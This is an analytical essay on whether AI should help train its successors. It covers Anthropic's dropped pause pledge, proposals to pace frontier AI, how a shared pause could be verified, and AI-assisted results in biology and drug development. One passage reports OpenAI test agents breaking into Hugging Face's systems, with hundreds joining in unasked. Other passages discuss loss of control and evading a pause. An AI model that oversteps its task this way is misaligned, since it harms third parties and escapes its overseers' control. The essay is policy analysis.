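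Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, was not persuaded by any such distinction. After reading her colleagues' report and the policy, she thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Because the estimates are so close to two, the answer depends on which models the policy covers, how long a doubling must last and whether other causes of progress count. Only Anthropic can settle those points, and no one else has most of the data. McCandlish said on November 5 that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that the company would publish in the coming weeks its own analysis of where it stood against the policy.

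## December 2025 to November 2026: deciding whether AI may train its successors

In December 2025, almost a year before METR reported that AI was probably speeding up Anthropic's work, Jared Kaplan told the Guardian that people would have to decide whether to let AI systems train themselves. Over the next twelve months, Anthropic dropped a promise to pause on its own, asked for a way to pause together with its rivals, and proposed a legal limit on how fast AI may improve AI.

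### Kaplan's "biggest decision"

The Guardian wrote that humanity would have to decide by 2030 whether to take the "ultimate risk" of letting AI systems train themselves to become more powerful (*ULTIMATE RISK AI PIONEER WARNS OF DANGER OF HUMANS LOSING CONTROL*, print version on Magzter). It quotes Kaplan directly for "ultimate risk" and "the biggest decision", but gives the 2030 deadline and the earliest date of 2027 in its own words, so readers can't tell how firmly he held those dates.

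Kaplan described recursive self-improvement that starts with an AI about as capable as the people who built it. He called allowing this perhaps the biggest decision, because once people are no longer involved, they cannot know where the process will end. Engineers could still check an AI's work against their own knowledge in the early steps, but a few steps later they would depend on one AI they did not fully understand to tell them whether another was safe.

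Kaplan worried that people would lose control of such systems and no longer know what the systems were doing, or that someone would use one to seize power. Making an AI more obedient would not prevent the second danger, since a would-be dictator wants an obedient AI. But Kaplan thought the same process could bring a beneficial intelligence explosion, so he did not simply call for a ban.

### Whether anyone would decide

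Kaplan urged governments and society to help decide whether AI may train its successors. But at the end of November 2026, Amodei was still asking Congress to give an agency the power to stop a company from training a dangerous model, so the decision remained mostly with the companies.

Allowing AI to train its successors is also easier than preventing it, because any one capable company can start the process alone, while preventing it requires all of them to refuse. If five companies were capable and each had an independent 80 percent chance of refusing, the chance that all five refuse would be only about one in three.

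It is hard to say what would count as deciding to let AI train its successors. A manager might tell a model to design its successor and start the training run. But a company might also allow it without ever meeting to discuss the question, by letting its agents use more compute without approval or by no longer reading the results of one experiment before the next begins.

Suppose people make 64 important choices in building a model, and each new model takes over half of those that remain. People then make 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Handing over the last choice is no bigger a change than any earlier step, but only then does AI build AI without human involvement, as in Clark's strict definition. A company that was comfortable with the earlier steps would have little reason to stop at this one.

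People can also stay formally in charge after they have stopped making most of the decisions. About 30,000 agents were working at Anthropic in August 2026. If each made 100 choices a day worth checking, and 1,000 people shared the checking, each choice would get about ten seconds of one person's attention.

A clear threshold would still be useful. Legislators can write a rule against a model training its successor with no person involved, and as long as someone has to approve each generation, that person can refuse. Anthropic's leaders treat full self-improvement as a threshold. The company told investors that it did not expect to be able to safely let Claude design models alone. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quoted Amodei calling this "dangerous and ill-advised for any AI company to do".

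But a company could obey a rule against the last step while taking all the others, and those may bring most of the acceleration. Andrew Yoon, of the AI safety nonprofit CivAI, made this objection to Amodei's proposals in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, saying they would let the industry get "dangerously close to the line". Companies seem more likely to drift gradually than to make a single decision, unless a law or their own rules require work to stop at set points until someone chooses to continue.

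### The pledge to pause

Anthropic used to have such a rule. Its original Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023, quoted by PC Gamer, "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if their growth outstrips the company's ability to follow its safety procedures. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that if Anthropic could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, it had to stop developing and deploying them, regardless of what its rivals did.

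Anthropic removed this commitment on February 24, 2026, in version 3.0 of the policy, less than three months after Kaplan's interview appeared. It promised instead to publish safety roadmaps, and risk reports every three to six months. Kaplan told Time magazine that unilateral commitments no longer made sense given the competition, according to AI Coachella Valley's *Anthropic Drops Hard Safety Pledge* (2026). Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

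Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the world might be less safe. *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) quotes the passage at greater length. Firstpost reported that the company also blamed a lack of effective regulation.

The fact that rivals would continue is not enough to support this argument. If a careful company has a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and a careless one has a 5 percent chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 5.95 percent when both carry on. If the careful company stops and the other does not change, the chance falls to 5 percent. In this example, the careful company's pause makes the world less safe only if it raises the careless company's risk above 5.95 percent.

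Amodei offers a reason to think that pausing alone could do harm. He believes in a "race to the top", in which Anthropic's safety practices attract employees and customers and so push other companies to copy them. He tells new recruits to explain to the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic. On this view, a company that falls behind loses some of its influence. He concedes that being ahead also speeds up the field, which counts against staying ahead. Anthropic has published no estimate of which effect is larger, so its claim that pausing alone would do harm is plausible but unproven.

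Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely thought it had broken its word. Anthropic then added some outside control in April, when it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold the company to its mission, the power to request external reviews of its risk reports and to approve the reviewers. But the company revised its policy four more times by July 8. Because Anthropic can rewrite its own rules so often, it cannot use them to convince a rival that it will stop.

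### What a shared pause would need

In June, Anthropic's Favaro and Clark said it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier AI development. They expected Anthropic to do so if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Fortune reported that Anthropic was urging an industrywide pause, but the company had asked for the means to pause, not for a pause to begin.

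They wrote that a meaningful pause would need several well-funded laboratories in more than one country to stop under the same conditions. The parties would have to agree in advance on what starts the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. Each would also need to confirm that the others had stopped. A company that secretly continues may come out of the pause ahead, and a company that suspects its rivals of this has a reason to cheat first.

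Favaro and Clark wrote that training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos. A silo is a large fixed structure with one purpose, so a satellite picture of it is strong evidence of what its owner can do. A satellite can also find a big data center, but it can't show whether the chips inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Inspectors would need to learn where the chips were and what they were computing without seeing customers' data or a company's methods.

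A training run that needs 100,000 chips for three months would take five years on a secret cluster of 5,000 chips, so someone evading a pause would do better to use part of a known large data center. But if better methods cut the necessary computation tenfold, the secret cluster could finish in six months. A pause that covers only large training runs therefore becomes easier to evade as researchers improve their methods in small experiments.

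The world has built verification for other dangerous technologies, such as the intermediate-range nuclear missiles covered by treaty, an example Favaro and Clark gave. But they noted that such systems, and the trust behind them, took decades to build, and "we don't have that long". One laboratory could pause at once, but they thought this would only change who was in front, without creating the wider public discussion they wanted.

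### From testing releases to slowing development

Later in June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed regulating AI roughly as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. A qualified third party would have to test models trained with more than a certain amount of compute. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research that could make the other dangers arrive sooner. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that posed unacceptable risks.

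Amodei said Anthropic had earlier asked only for transparency because nobody knew what the dangers would look like and lawmakers might have required useless precautions. He now thought the dangers were clear enough for binding rules. He also thought the most powerful systems might one day need stricter rules, more like those for nuclear materials than those for airplanes.

A rule about releases would do little to settle Kaplan's question, because a company could use an unreleased model to build the next one, and that one to build another, without offering any of them to the public. Amodei's later proposals dealt with this gap by moving the checks to an earlier stage.

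In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for AI's capabilities to improve more slowly. One reason he gave was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to help build its successors. METR later found that the pace had doubled, which supports his general claim, but its published figures don't show whether the change came in the summer.

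His other reason was a July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills when they broke into Hugging Face's systems, and METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined in. Nobody was hurt. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months, more capable agents that behaved as badly could take over much of the internet through a lasting network of hijacked computers. No one can check this forecast against past cases, but the attack showed that agents could cooperate on something nobody had asked them to do.

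He proposed three steps. Each leading company would give outside evaluators access like an employee's, so they could check how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of AI development, with government help where competition law is an obstacle. Democracies would then try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to admitting outside evaluators without waiting for other companies to do the same.

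Amodei's answer to the problem of verification is to have evaluators inside companies, where they can see what the chips are doing. He compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Thezvi writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. The arrangement also works only in companies that agree to it, which makes it a poor model for checking a rival government.

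### How much time the proposals would gain

Amodei thought even "an extra year or two" before AI reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time to make AI safer. He rejected earlier calls for a pause because the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. He compared trying to learn from them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He believed that by 2026 the models were capable enough to learn from.

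If critical capabilities are T years away and progress slows to a fraction f of its present speed, the time gained is

T × (1/f − 1)

If the danger is two years away, gaining one more year would require slowing progress to two-thirds of its present speed, and gaining two more would require slowing it to half. Halving the speed would roughly undo the doubling that METR measured. If the danger were only one year away, gaining two years would require slowing progress to a third of its present speed.

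The measures Anthropic had taken by November were much smaller. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, repeated that stopping or pausing was "both infeasible and undesirable", but announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining, the first stage in building its next model, from November 2026 to January 2027. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reported that the company wanted time to protect the new model against theft and to make it behave more reliably. Anthropic was ready to wait longer if these improvements were not good enough by January, and it continued smaller research projects in the meantime.

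A six-week delay is valuable if there is a specific problem to fix, but it would take nearly nine such delays to gain a year. A waiting period is more important for Kaplan's question. Anthropic began a trial in which, after training a model that advances the frontier, it waits 14 days before using the model for research on more capable successors. Work on safety and security is exempt. Amodei wanted Congress to require all leading companies to wait 60 to 90 days, and to let an agency extend the wait. He compared this to the control rods that keep a nuclear reaction from running away.

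The table shows the largest effect each wait could have. The middle column assumes that each model helps build the next and that everything else takes no time. The last column assumes that a company now produces a new model every six months.

| Waiting period | Most generations per year | Longest increase in the time between models |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 26 | 8 percent |
| 60 days | 6 | 33 percent |
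| 90 days | 4 | 49 percent |

The true delay would be shorter, since people and older models would keep working during the wait. A waiting period mainly slows a runaway process, whose generations might otherwise follow each other within days, and has little effect on a slow one. It also sets a date on which a company has to choose whether to let the new model take part. But it limits only the number of generations, and four very large improvements in a year could still be dangerous. This is why Yoon thought Amodei's proposals would not stop progress from accelerating dramatically.

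Amodei also asked for mandatory risk assessments before training and internal use, independent testing, embedded evaluators, and safety standards that rise with a model's capabilities. Authorities would be able to stop training as well as releases. These powers would give a government a real part in the decision if it could recognize a dangerous model. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project doubt that it could, and warned that regulators might give dangerous development a "stamp of approval".

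### How rivals and governments responded

In December 2025, the same month Kaplan voiced his concern, OpenAI wrote in a blog post that self-improvement could be dangerous if researchers did not share information about it, according to Axios. After Amodei's September essay, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed on the need to slow down and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Neither Altman nor Musk had endorsed the whole plan, Outlook India noted in *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*.

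Employees organized more than most executives did. More than a thousand people at leading AI companies signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier*, which the Criminal Law Library Blog describes. They asked governments to help build the technical means and institutions to keep AI under human oversight, but did not call for research to stop.

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposed anything resembling a cartel and told laboratories to police themselves. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18. Anthropic also kept going, releasing its most powerful models so far on November 9. "We called for pacing, not pausing," its head of product management for research, Dianne Penn, told CNBC.

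President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI, wins". David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council of science advisers, argued that if Amodei really believed AI could end humanity, he should not be running Anthropic. The White House still adopted part of the idea. On September 29, Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls and outside auditors. The United States and China also agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, but China's Global Times dismissed Amodei's proposal as an attempt to preserve American dominance.

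Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar wanted much stricter limits on AI than Amodei did. Their bill would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced development until federal rules were in place. "When you are racing towards a cliff," Sanders said, "you don't just ease up on the gas pedal." By the end of November, companies and governments had made several voluntary promises, but American companies remained free to use AI to build AI.

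### Whether Anthropic's motives matter

Some critics suspect that a leading company gains when everyone has to slow down, because it keeps its lead. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the video company Argil, argued that rules written for companies with many lawyers would let those companies shut out newcomers. He also asked who would control the regulators. A critic on social media instead accused Anthropic of missing its own schedule and wanting competitors to wait for it.

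Either could be true at some point, depending on the type of rule and who leads. A general freeze protects the leader, while a waiting period only for models that advance the frontier burdens the leader more and lets others catch up. Anthropic would also lose something in a freeze, because it relies on new models for most of its revenue. Amodei's rules would apply to companies at or near the frontier, which makes them easier on small firms but leaves Le Pogam's question about regulators unanswered.

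Others regard the warnings as advertising. The analyst Rob Enderle told SiliconANGLE (2026) that the June essay was more about strategic marketing than about restraining AI developers, although he thought the productivity gains were probably real. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) pointed out that the essay appeared soon after the company filed to sell shares. Amodei replied in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that people worry about AI because its risks are real, not because the industry needs better publicity. The writer Ojha, in *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, sees a sense of duty in his essays and does not believe he is protecting his market position.

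Amodei's warnings about AI can be sincere and still promote Anthropic's products. In the November essay, he mentioned that Anthropic was replacing outside software with its own for security reasons and that Claude had sped up the work. Mynavi News reported that shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell that day. Investors evidently took a passage about security as a sign of what Claude could do.

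The company's sacrifices are better evidence than its chief executive's writing. Amodei says Anthropic probably gave up a significant part of a several-month lead by holding back its Mythos models, but outsiders cannot measure that loss. The six-week delay is also ambiguous, because only Anthropic knows whether it would otherwise have been ready in November. According to Freedom Bunker, Anthropic's prospectus had already disclosed a postponement of more than a month in October, as a precaution against theft. This makes it less likely that Anthropic invented the security explanation for the essay, but doesn't show that the company chose the delay freely.

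Anthropic's lobbying is harder to reconcile with the essays. Charlie Bullock, of the policy institute LawAI, agreed with many of Amodei's proposals but noted that the company had supported only one federal bill, an industry draft from October that would override certain state laws and let the government block dangerous models only if they posed imminent catastrophic harm. In his November essay, Amodei opposes broad limits on state laws and asks for stronger powers to block models. Bullock suggested writing the bill that Amodei describes and seeing whether Anthropic supports it, which would be much more informative than guessing at his motives.

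In June, Tom's Hardware raised the complaint that Anthropic keeps building what it warns against, which could apply even if Anthropic is sincere. Amodei again defends the company by appealing to the race to the top, and promises to stop if he ever comes to believe that nobody can build AI safely. Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic's example makes others race toward more powerful AI as well as toward better safety, and that even the best current practices are "woefully inadequate". He also sees no explanation of how Amodei would find out that safety was impossible. This gap is serious because in February Anthropic dropped the rule that would have required it to stop when its safeguards fell behind.

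### Less careful rivals and later cures

Amodei wants to gain a year or two, but he also writes that leading American laboratories are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. A one-year delay by American companies alone would usually erase that lead. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he also wants to slow China down. He supports limits on selling it advanced chips and chipmaking machines, stronger protection against the theft of models, and measures against distillation, in which a company trains a model on the answers of a better one.

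*America First*, a post on the blog mtslive, is more optimistic. It argues that only the United States can produce a frontier model, so it might be able to slow progress without China's agreement. This would work best if Chinese laboratories mostly follow American ones, because a slower leader gives them less to copy. If they can advance on their own, the United States could delay much less. In November, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI was only 0.6 points behind OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on one index, though a laboratory can score that well by following closely, without being able to lead.

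Slowing AI would also delay whatever cures it brings. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wants to offset this by speeding up the approval of medicines. He suggests that regulators prepare to accept AI predictions of whether a drug is toxic, and early measurements in place of results that take years to appear. Reforms that saved two years would make up for a two-year slowdown in AI, so patients would get a new drug no later than they would with neither. But with the reforms and no slowdown, they would get it two years sooner.

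Whether a slowdown justifies delaying medical benefits depends on how much it reduces the danger. Suppose a catastrophe would destroy 50 years of medical benefits, with each year's benefits worth the same. A one-year delay then breaks even if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by two percentage points, before counting the people the catastrophe would kill. If researchers could use the year to make AI much safer, the delay would easily meet that threshold. If a less careful company took the lead instead, patients would wait a year longer and face greater danger.

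## Results in biology and medicine by late 2026

A slowdown in AI delays cures only if AI would otherwise produce them. Nobody could prove Amodei's biology forecast wrong in late 2026, because its five to ten years start only when powerful AI arrives. But his argument about limiting factors already applies to weaker AI. If experiments and approvals set the pace once thinking is plentiful, AI should greatly shorten the time a project spends on thinking and leave the time spent on everything else about the same.

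### What Claude found

In spring 2026, Anthropic formed a biology research group with its own laboratory to see whether general AI models could speed up the discovery of useful molecular machines in nature. CRISPR gene editing grew out of such a discovery. On September 23, the company announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system* (2026) that Claude had found a system resembling CRISPR "with only high-level direction from our scientists".

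The scientists had asked Claude to search public databases for interesting new reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. About 950 Claude agents examined more than 200,000 of these enzymes in 21 hours and processed 210 million tokens, according to *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system* (Goel, 2026). The agents picked out 3,500 candidates and wrote reports on the best 20.

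One agent noticed a regularly repeating stretch of DNA next to the gene for an unusual reverse transcriptase. It counted the repeats, measured the gaps between them, searched the literature for earlier descriptions and filed a report for people to review. Ordinary search programs sort sequences by features specified in advance, so they can miss unusual patterns nobody thought to look for. Anthropic estimated that an experienced scientist would need weeks to months to do such an analysis, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*.

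Anthropic named the system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptase. It occurs mainly in viruses that infect bacteria. The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* noted that biologists already knew the enzyme. The claimed novelty is therefore the repeats and an extra protein whose function nobody knows.

People did all the laboratory work, according to Business Today's *Claude finds novel enzyme in DNA*. Their first experiments indicated that the repeats produce a set of separate short RNAs. CRISPR uses short RNAs to guide an enzyme to matching DNA, so ART might work similarly. But Anthropic had not worked out what ART does, and no journal had reviewed the research.

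Amodei wrote on X that the company suspected ART "could represent a new gene editing mechanism". Aaron Engelhart, a geneticist at the University of Minnesota, told CNN that the results were very interesting but did not demonstrate gene editing. Research on ART is about where research on CRISPR was in the 1980s, when biologists had noticed the repeats but did not yet know what they did.

If turning such an oddity into a useful tool takes five years, including two months for the first search, an AI that finishes the search in a day shortens the whole process by about 3 percent. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London made the same point, saying that most of the work lies between an "interesting pattern" and "useful knowledge".

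### The dispute over who found it first

A few days after the announcement, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that his unpublished research described "essentially the same finding". The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reported that his team had been sharing its research with Claude. The Russian news site The Insider, summarizing an interview he gave to the New York Times, reported that he had studied the enzymes for four years. He said he found them in 2022 and that his group identified the associated RNAs more than a year before Anthropic's announcement. They did this by analyzing data from the same 2022 experiment that Claude, by Anthropic's account, had found by itself. Over three years he had uploaded drafts of his dissertation and a manuscript about the enzymes.

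Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier published description of ART. This does not contradict Mestre, whose work was unpublished. Anthropic also said that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its molecular biologists had no access to them.

Mestre did not accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking his work, and said he could not prove that it had. He thought information about his research might have reached Claude through training, but found it more plausible that people had guided the search more than Anthropic's description suggests.

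*Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, the preprint by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, offers some evidence that Claude did not simply remember Mestre's thesis. The session records show Claude recognizing the repeats by reading the DNA itself, and the researchers linked this to signals inside the model, Claude Mythos 5, that respond to repeated DNA. This evidence cannot rule out that something in Claude's training made this enzyme seem worth a closer look.

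Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin pointed out that four of the preprint's six authors are senior molecular biologists. Peter Yoon, listed first among them, used to work in the laboratory of Jennifer Doudna, who shared a Nobel Prize for CRISPR. Biologists with this experience know which family of enzymes is worth searching and which of 20 reports to follow up in the laboratory. Even if Claude did the search alone, these human choices were a large part of the discovery.

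Another possibility is that both groups found ART independently, as often happens in science. This would support Amodei's view that biologists could make many discoveries from what they already have. It would also mean that people had made this discovery without an autonomous search, so Claude's contribution was to make it public sooner. Comparing 21 hours with four years would still be unfair, because Mestre's group did not spend four years on the search alone.

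Thomas Wolf proposed testing whether a model can arrive at a recent discovery that it has not seen. Mestre's unpublished research could have been almost exactly this test if he had never shown it to Claude. As it is, outsiders have to rely on Anthropic's word about the training data.

### Drugs that AI helped to find

The best-documented AI drug is rentosertib, from Insilico Medicine. It treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs that usually kills within a few years of diagnosis. Insilico used AI to pick the target, a protein called TNIK, and to design a molecule that blocks it.

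In the phase 2a trial, whose results appeared in 2025, 71 patients in China took the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. According to AJMC's *AI derived therapy for IPF shows potential in phase 2a trial*, 17 received the placebo and 18 received each of three doses. The researchers measured how much air patients could blow out after a deep breath, which normally falls as the disease advances. Drug Discovery and Development reported that it rose by an average of 98 milliliters on the highest dose and fell by 20 on the placebo. But seven patients stopped treatment because of liver problems, and only 12 of the 18 on the highest dose completed the treatment.

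A trial with 17 or 18 patients per group can reliably detect only an effect of nearly one standard deviation or more, by the rule of thumb n ≈ 16/d². It would often miss a smaller real effect, and chance could make an effect look large. The trial justified a larger one but did not establish that the drug works. A separate phase 2a trial in the United States is meant to enroll 60 patients, according to *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline*.

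Insilico Medicine (2026) announced on September 9 that the first patient in its phase 3 trial had received rentosertib. The company plans to enroll 320 patients at 47 Chinese centers and treat each for 52 weeks. If the patients are split into two equal groups, the trial could detect an effect about a third as large as the earlier, smaller trial could.

Insilico also reports that rentosertib reduced patients' "biological age" on six aging clocks, which estimate age from measurements of the body. Amodei wanted a biomarker that researchers could not improve without slowing aging, and nobody has shown that these clocks meet that standard. A patient whose lungs recover may look younger on a clock without aging any more slowly.

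Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill, has stronger clinical results but a weaker connection to AI. Takeda bought it from Nimbus Therapeutics for $4 billion. BioSpace's *Takeda's AI-designed pill bests BMS' Sotyktu in head-to-head psoriasis trial* describes it as designed with AI, which can mean anything from ranking known molecules to inventing new ones. Bristol Myers Squibb already sold Sotyktu, a drug for the same target, so Nimbus did not need AI to discover that the target mattered.

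Takeda (2026) reported that after 16 weeks in two phase 3 trials, about 70 percent of patients on zasocitinib had clear or almost clear skin, compared with about 31 percent on apremilast, an older pill, and 12 percent on a placebo. Serious adverse events were more common on zasocitinib (3 percent) than on apremilast (1.5 percent). In a later trial, more than 35 percent of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin, over 2.5 times the share on Sotyktu. The FDA accepted Takeda's application for priority review and is due to decide in the first quarter of 2027.

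Zasocitinib is clearly effective, but so are its newest rivals. Fierce Biotech's *Takeda clears path to FDA with phase 3 data* (2026) compared it with a recently approved Johnson & Johnson pill and another company's experimental drug that acts on the same target as zasocitinib, and both had results in a similar range. Comparisons between separate trials are unreliable, but these give no sign that AI produced a drug far better than the rest of the industry could make.

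### Where the years go

Rentosertib's development timeline shows which steps AI has shortened. The first figure comes from *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*, and the others come from reports of the drug's trials.

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Choosing the target and designing a candidate drug | About 18 months |
| From the candidate to the end of phase 1 | About 12 months |
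| Treating each patient in phase 2a | 12 weeks |
| Treating each patient in phase 3 | 52 weeks |
| From the start of phase 3 to approval | Three to four years |

Zuojun Xu, who leads the phase 3 trial, estimated the last figure for "favorable conditions". It would mean approval in 2029 or 2030.

If choosing a target and designing a drug would have taken four and a half years without AI, and trials take the average of about seven and a half, AI cuts the total from 12 years to nine, making development 1.33 times as fast. Designing the drug instantly would save only another year and a half.

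Each patient in rentosertib's phase 3 trial needs a year of treatment because the trial measures how much lung function declines in a year. Amodei hoped that a very effective drug could get through all its trials in about a year, but this treatment alone takes that long. Still, it accounts for only one of the three to four years between the start of phase 3 and approval. Much of the rest goes to recruiting patients, analyzing the results and reviewing the application, and better organization or new rules could shorten those steps without shortening the treatment.

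Zasocitinib is a good test of Amodei's argument that strong drugs need smaller trials. By standard formulas, fewer than 20 patients per group would be enough to distinguish 70 percent from 12 percent, and a few dozen for the comparison with apremilast. But Takeda based its application on results from nearly 3,000 patients, some of whom it followed for 60 weeks. Large trials can find rare side effects, and long ones show whether the benefit lasts. Both matter especially for psoriasis, which patients may treat for decades and for which other good drugs exist. Amodei's argument works better for fatal diseases with no treatment, where regulators might accept less evidence.

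Insilico chose nine new candidate drugs in the first nine months of 2026, its fastest pace so far. That increases the number of drugs in development but does not bring any of them to patients sooner. Counting only one trial per phase, rentosertib's trials total 469 people (78 healthy volunteers, then 71 and 320 patients). If all nine candidates got equally far, they would need more than 4,200 people at that rate. Most will probably fail earlier, but a large increase in candidates would still make volunteers and trial centers scarcer.

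Faster drug design would help patients much more if the drugs also failed less often. *AI Meets IPF*, a 2025 paper by the researchers behind the phase 2a trial, said that no drug discovered with AI had yet successfully passed through clinical testing. Zasocitinib may change that, depending on how much credit AI deserves for it, but one or two successes are too few to establish a success rate.

### Novices in the laboratory

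Amodei expects powerful AI to direct people who do experiments by hand. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested a much weaker version of this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. To study whether language models might help amateurs acquire dangerous skills, they recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. Half could use only the internet, and the rest could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Everyone had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to learn tasks that together model how a laboratory makes a virus from its genetic sequence.

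Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2 percent) completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6 percent). With so few successes, the result is compatible with models reducing the success rate to a quarter of what it would otherwise be or raising it 2.6-fold. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without models and 40 percent with them. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

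The models did seem to help with parts of the work. Of the participants with models, 69 percent succeeded at keeping cells alive, compared with 55 percent of those without, a difference that just missed the usual standard for statistical significance. Participants with models were also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. After the trial, the team pooled all the tasks and estimated that models made success 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.6.

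The trial ran from June to August 2025, and GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 became available only in its last weeks, so it doesn't show what the models of late 2026 can do. It also doesn't show how useful the models are to trained biologists, who can spot wrong answers and ask better questions. Participants who used the models more intensively did no better at keeping cells alive than those who used them less, which suggests that they didn't know how to get useful help. Participants in both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, perhaps because videos show how to hold a dish or what healthy cells look like.

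The result is still a reason for caution about benchmarks. Models had already outperformed experts on written tests of laboratory knowledge, but they did not give beginners a comparable advantage when working with real equipment.

### Why mathematics moved faster

Biology has no counterpart to the 722 mathematics manuscripts that OpenAI published in October 2026. Mathematical research doesn't require animals or patients, whether a person or a model does it. A computer can check many of the proofs because they are in a formal language, but the rest may contain errors, so somebody has to read them. If one mathematician needed a week for each manuscript, checking all 722 by hand would take nearly 14 years. Human checking therefore limits even mathematics once ideas are easy to produce, though formal proofs can avoid that limit.

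This fits Amodei's argument, but there are other explanations. Models may be better at mathematics than at biology because developers can train them by rewarding proofs and programs that pass an automatic check, whereas a biological hypothesis may take months to test. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, models often suggested wrong DNA sequences and reagents when participants had to assemble DNA. Faster laboratories would not have prevented these failures of knowledge and reasoning, though better models might.

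In mathematics, a manuscript counts as a result when it appears, while in medicine a drug counts only after its trials. Insilico's nine drug candidates are therefore more comparable to the manuscripts than an approved medicine is. Announcements in mathematics have also led to disputes over originality. Scripps News compared Mestre's complaint with those that mathematicians made after OpenAI said it had solved a famous problem.

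A comparison within biology avoids some of these difficulties. Claude's agents searched the databases for ART in 21 hours, but more than a month later Anthropic's announcement still described ART's function as unknown. Models look better where the laboratory test is simple. Claude designed proteins to stick to 15 chosen targets, with little human help after the first instructions. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* reported that over 20 percent of the designs worked, though the rate varied from 90 percent on some targets to zero on others. A test of whether one protein sticks to another gives a clear answer even if nobody knows what the protein does in a living animal.

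Yuval Elani of Imperial College London told CNN that in biology, intelligence at some point "has to be expressed in the physical world". From what he had seen, he thought robots were not close to doing the fiddly, one-off tasks a good student does almost by instinct. The evidence so far therefore supports Amodei's explanation of why biology is slow more than his expectation that AI will find ways around the delays. The delays are already visible, but the workarounds he hopes for, such as cell models that can replace long trials, have not yet shortened either drug's development.

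### Testing the tenfold claim

The most direct test is to count major discoveries. Amodei estimates that biologists make about one a year and expects AI to raise this to at least ten. If discoveries arrive at random, a year with five or more would occur about once in 270 years at the old rate, while a year with fewer than five would occur about 3 percent of the time at ten a year. An accurate count for one year could therefore distinguish the two rates. A doubling would be much harder to detect. It would produce an average of six discoveries in three years, but even at the old rate there would be about an 8 percent chance of six or more in that period.

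Major discoveries are hard to recognize at first. Nobody in the 1980s would have counted the CRISPR repeats among them. A fair count would need judges to apply the same standard to recent and earlier years, using only what scientists knew shortly after each discovery. Otherwise the count for recent years would be too low because their best findings had not yet proved their worth, or too high because companies promote them heavily.

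Other measurements would give earlier, weaker evidence.

| Measurement | Supports a tenfold rise | Counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude's other 19 top candidates | Several prove to be important new systems | ART is the only one that leads anywhere |
| Time to find out what ART does | A year or so | Many years, despite better models |
| AI-designed drugs in phase 2 | They succeed much more often than other drugs | They succeed about as often |
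| Time from first trial to approval | It falls well below seven and a half years | It stays there |
| Laboratory trials like Hong's, with trained biologists and newer models | Teams with AI finish many more projects | They write better plans but finish no more |

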